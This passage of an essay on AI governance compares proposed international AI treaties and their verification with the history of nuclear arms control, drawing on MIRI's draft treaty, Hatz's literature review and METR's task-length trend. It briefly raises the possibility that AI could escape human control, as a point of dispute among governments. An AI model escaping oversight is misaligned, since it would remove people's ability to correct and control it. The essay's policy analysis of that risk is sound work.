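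*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also create an international agency with the power to authorise AI development. If a project exceeded the treaty's limits without authorisation, members would assume it was meant to build superintelligence. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee similarly proposed treating any uranium mine under national control as a violation. Under either rule, inspectors would not have to work out what the owners intended, which was the main difficulty with Soviet biological laboratories.

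The better AI proposals try to avoid Baruch's worst mistake, which was to make the Soviet Union go first. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have everyone stop together. Its supporters admit that this would sacrifice the American lead, might expose sensitive information to inspectors and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think racing is more dangerous.

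China might still object that a halt would freeze it in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal with that result, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Control over advanced chips gives American negotiators a benefit they could offer or withhold immediately, which Baruch lacked. But the threat would give China another reason to make its own chips, just as fear of sanctions made Germany and Italy try to depend less on trade in the 1930s.

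Problems with verification could delay an agreement even if both governments wanted one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI with the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow three. They failed to agree, and that summer banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground testing continued for decades. A similar compromise on AI might limit large data centres, which are visible in satellite images, but leave out research on algorithms, which is not.

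Inspecting Soviet nuclear plants in 1946 would have revealed targets for American bombers. Inspecting data centres would be less dangerous in this respect, because governments already know where many of the largest ones are. The greater risk would be to the commercial and military secrets on their computers. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to recommend doing the technical work now, even if a political agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts. He also advises against planning only for the worst case, because negotiators who insist on catching every conceivable violation may end up with no inspections at all, as in 1963.

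### How much the nuclear comparison can teach

People were comparing AI with nuclear weapons well before the pacing dispute. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that leading AI scientists had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had proposed an AI version of the IAEA, and Altman had proposed an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

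Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed the academic side of this debate in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched databases and the web for works in English that use nuclear history or policy to make recommendations about AI, then added others from their reference lists. She sorted the resulting 43 works by the problem they address.

| Problem | What researchers take from the nuclear case |
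|---|---|
| Governing a new technology early | Attempts at secrecy and the plans for international control |
| International security | Deterrence, races and control of scarce materials |
| International institutions | The IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and methods of verification |
| Domestic safety | Licensing, accident reporting and liability for nuclear power |

Hatz's main claim is that a comparison can help even when the two cases are very different. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that make it easier to say exactly how the cases differ. It can also reveal what to avoid, as when researchers study the IAEA and conclude that a copy of it would not work for AI. Finally, it can make radical proposals seem worth discussing. For example, the American government once seriously offered to give up its atomic bombs to an international authority, so an international authority over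 AI chips is not too strange to consider.

The claim about warnings is the most convincing. To conclude that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, researchers have to identify what made it work and explain why that is missing. Nuclear history also makes proposals seem worth discussing, but this is a weaker benefit because it has the same effect on bad proposals. Besides the Baruch Plan, that history includes Russell's ultimatum and the plans to bomb China's nuclear plants, both of which MAIM's supporters cite as precedents.

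Hatz's review included only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations, and left out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough detail. Most of her sample therefore comes from people who thought the comparison worth making. Her review can show how they use the comparison, but not how often it misleads policymakers.

Critics raise four main objections to the analogy.

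AI is a general-purpose technology, so strict limits on it could hold back medicine and many other fields, whereas giving up nuclear weapons need not. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of their essay and that they edited it.) Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The objection is strong against proposals to control AI in general but weaker against limits on a few very large training projects, which most users would notice only as a delay in getting better models.

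Private companies build AI, while governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules. But a government can regulate companies on its own territory without a rival's agreement, so nuclear power stations may be a better model than nuclear weapons. Some researchers in Hatz's review recommend the nuclear industry's rule that developers must show their risks are below a fixed limit before going ahead, and Altman and Brockman's November proposal is similar. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also consider domestic rules more urgent than international ones.

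The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is probably that AI is easy to copy. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, but someone who steals a finished model can run it on rented computers. "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", a *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons quotes, argues that the nuclear world has nothing comparable to the public release of a powerful and adaptable system. Controls on chips can limit who trains the most advanced models, but they do much less about a model that is already public. MIRI accepts this limit and wants to stop the underlying research too, which makes its proposal more consistent but much harder to enforce.

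Governments and scientists also disagree about how dangerous AI is, including whether it could escape human control, whereas Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do. This disagreement makes a treaty less likely, but agreement about the bomb's danger did not produce one in 1946. Truman and Stalin both understood the bomb's power, and that made Stalin want one. A frightening demonstration of AI might likewise persuade governments to race rather than stop.

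Khong says policymakers use analogies for several tasks. Of these, the nuclear analogy seems most useful for identifying dangers and least useful for estimating a policy's chance of success. For example, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work Hatz reviewed, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. That warning depends on how governments treat each other, so it would apply to almost any valuable technology. How well inspections would work depends on the technology itself, so nuclear experience is a much less reliable guide to their effectiveness.

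### Negotiating while AI advances

According to a summary of his essay *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that Cold War doctrines and treaties made nuclear weapons manageable in some sense, and that AI has no equivalent. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles until 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima and a decade after they nearly went to war over Cuba.

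*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Anthropic has made the same point about verification. The company noted that the inspections and trust behind agreements such as the INF Treaty took decades to build and said that "we don't have that long."

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and rates each model by the longest tasks, mostly in software, that it completes half the time. The best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for a year, that would increase tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

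| Negotiation | Duration | Increase in task length at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, October 1996 to December 1997 | 14 months | 15-fold |
| Rules on autonomous weapons, planned for 2027 and 2028 | 24 months | 100-fold |
| First strategic arms talks, November 1969 to May 1972 | 30 months | 320-fold |
| INF Treaty, November 1981 to December 1987 | 73 months | More than a million-fold |

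The last figure is not a sensible forecast. It implies tasks that would take one person about 17,000 years, and a shortage of chips, power or data would probably slow progress long before then. The trend is more plausible over one or two years. In that time, a treaty that defined dangerous AI by what the best models could do when talks began might be out of date before governments signed it.

METR's measure is a poor guide to military power. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long is not ten times as useful to an army, which also needs factories, trained people and weapons. The measure's 50% success rate is also far too low for some military purposes, such as destroying all of an enemy's nuclear launchers at once. The measure is more relevant to cyberattacks, where the work is mostly software and an attacker can often try again after failing.

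The speed of AI progress is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A limit on chips or data centres would go out of date more slowly than a list of forbidden capabilities, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Governments would still have to lower the limit as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait also avoids part of the problem, because it applies to each new model whatever it can do.

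*The Scramble*, an essay about preparing for an AI slowdown, argues that governments facing superintelligence will have even less time than a quick treaty would need. Its historical model is the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the main decisions in thirteen days with incomplete information. It predicts that governments will not have years to create a specialist agency and will have to use whatever they already have.

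This is a good argument for what the AI employees requested in July. Kennedy could choose a blockade because he already had a navy, but a president who wanted to pause AI development in 2026 had no tested way to check that China was pausing too. Developing one would be a much smaller burden than an unnecessary pause, and would not commit either country to slowing down. The methods might be useful even if the danger turned out to be smaller than Amodei fears, because governments could use them to check a narrower agreement.
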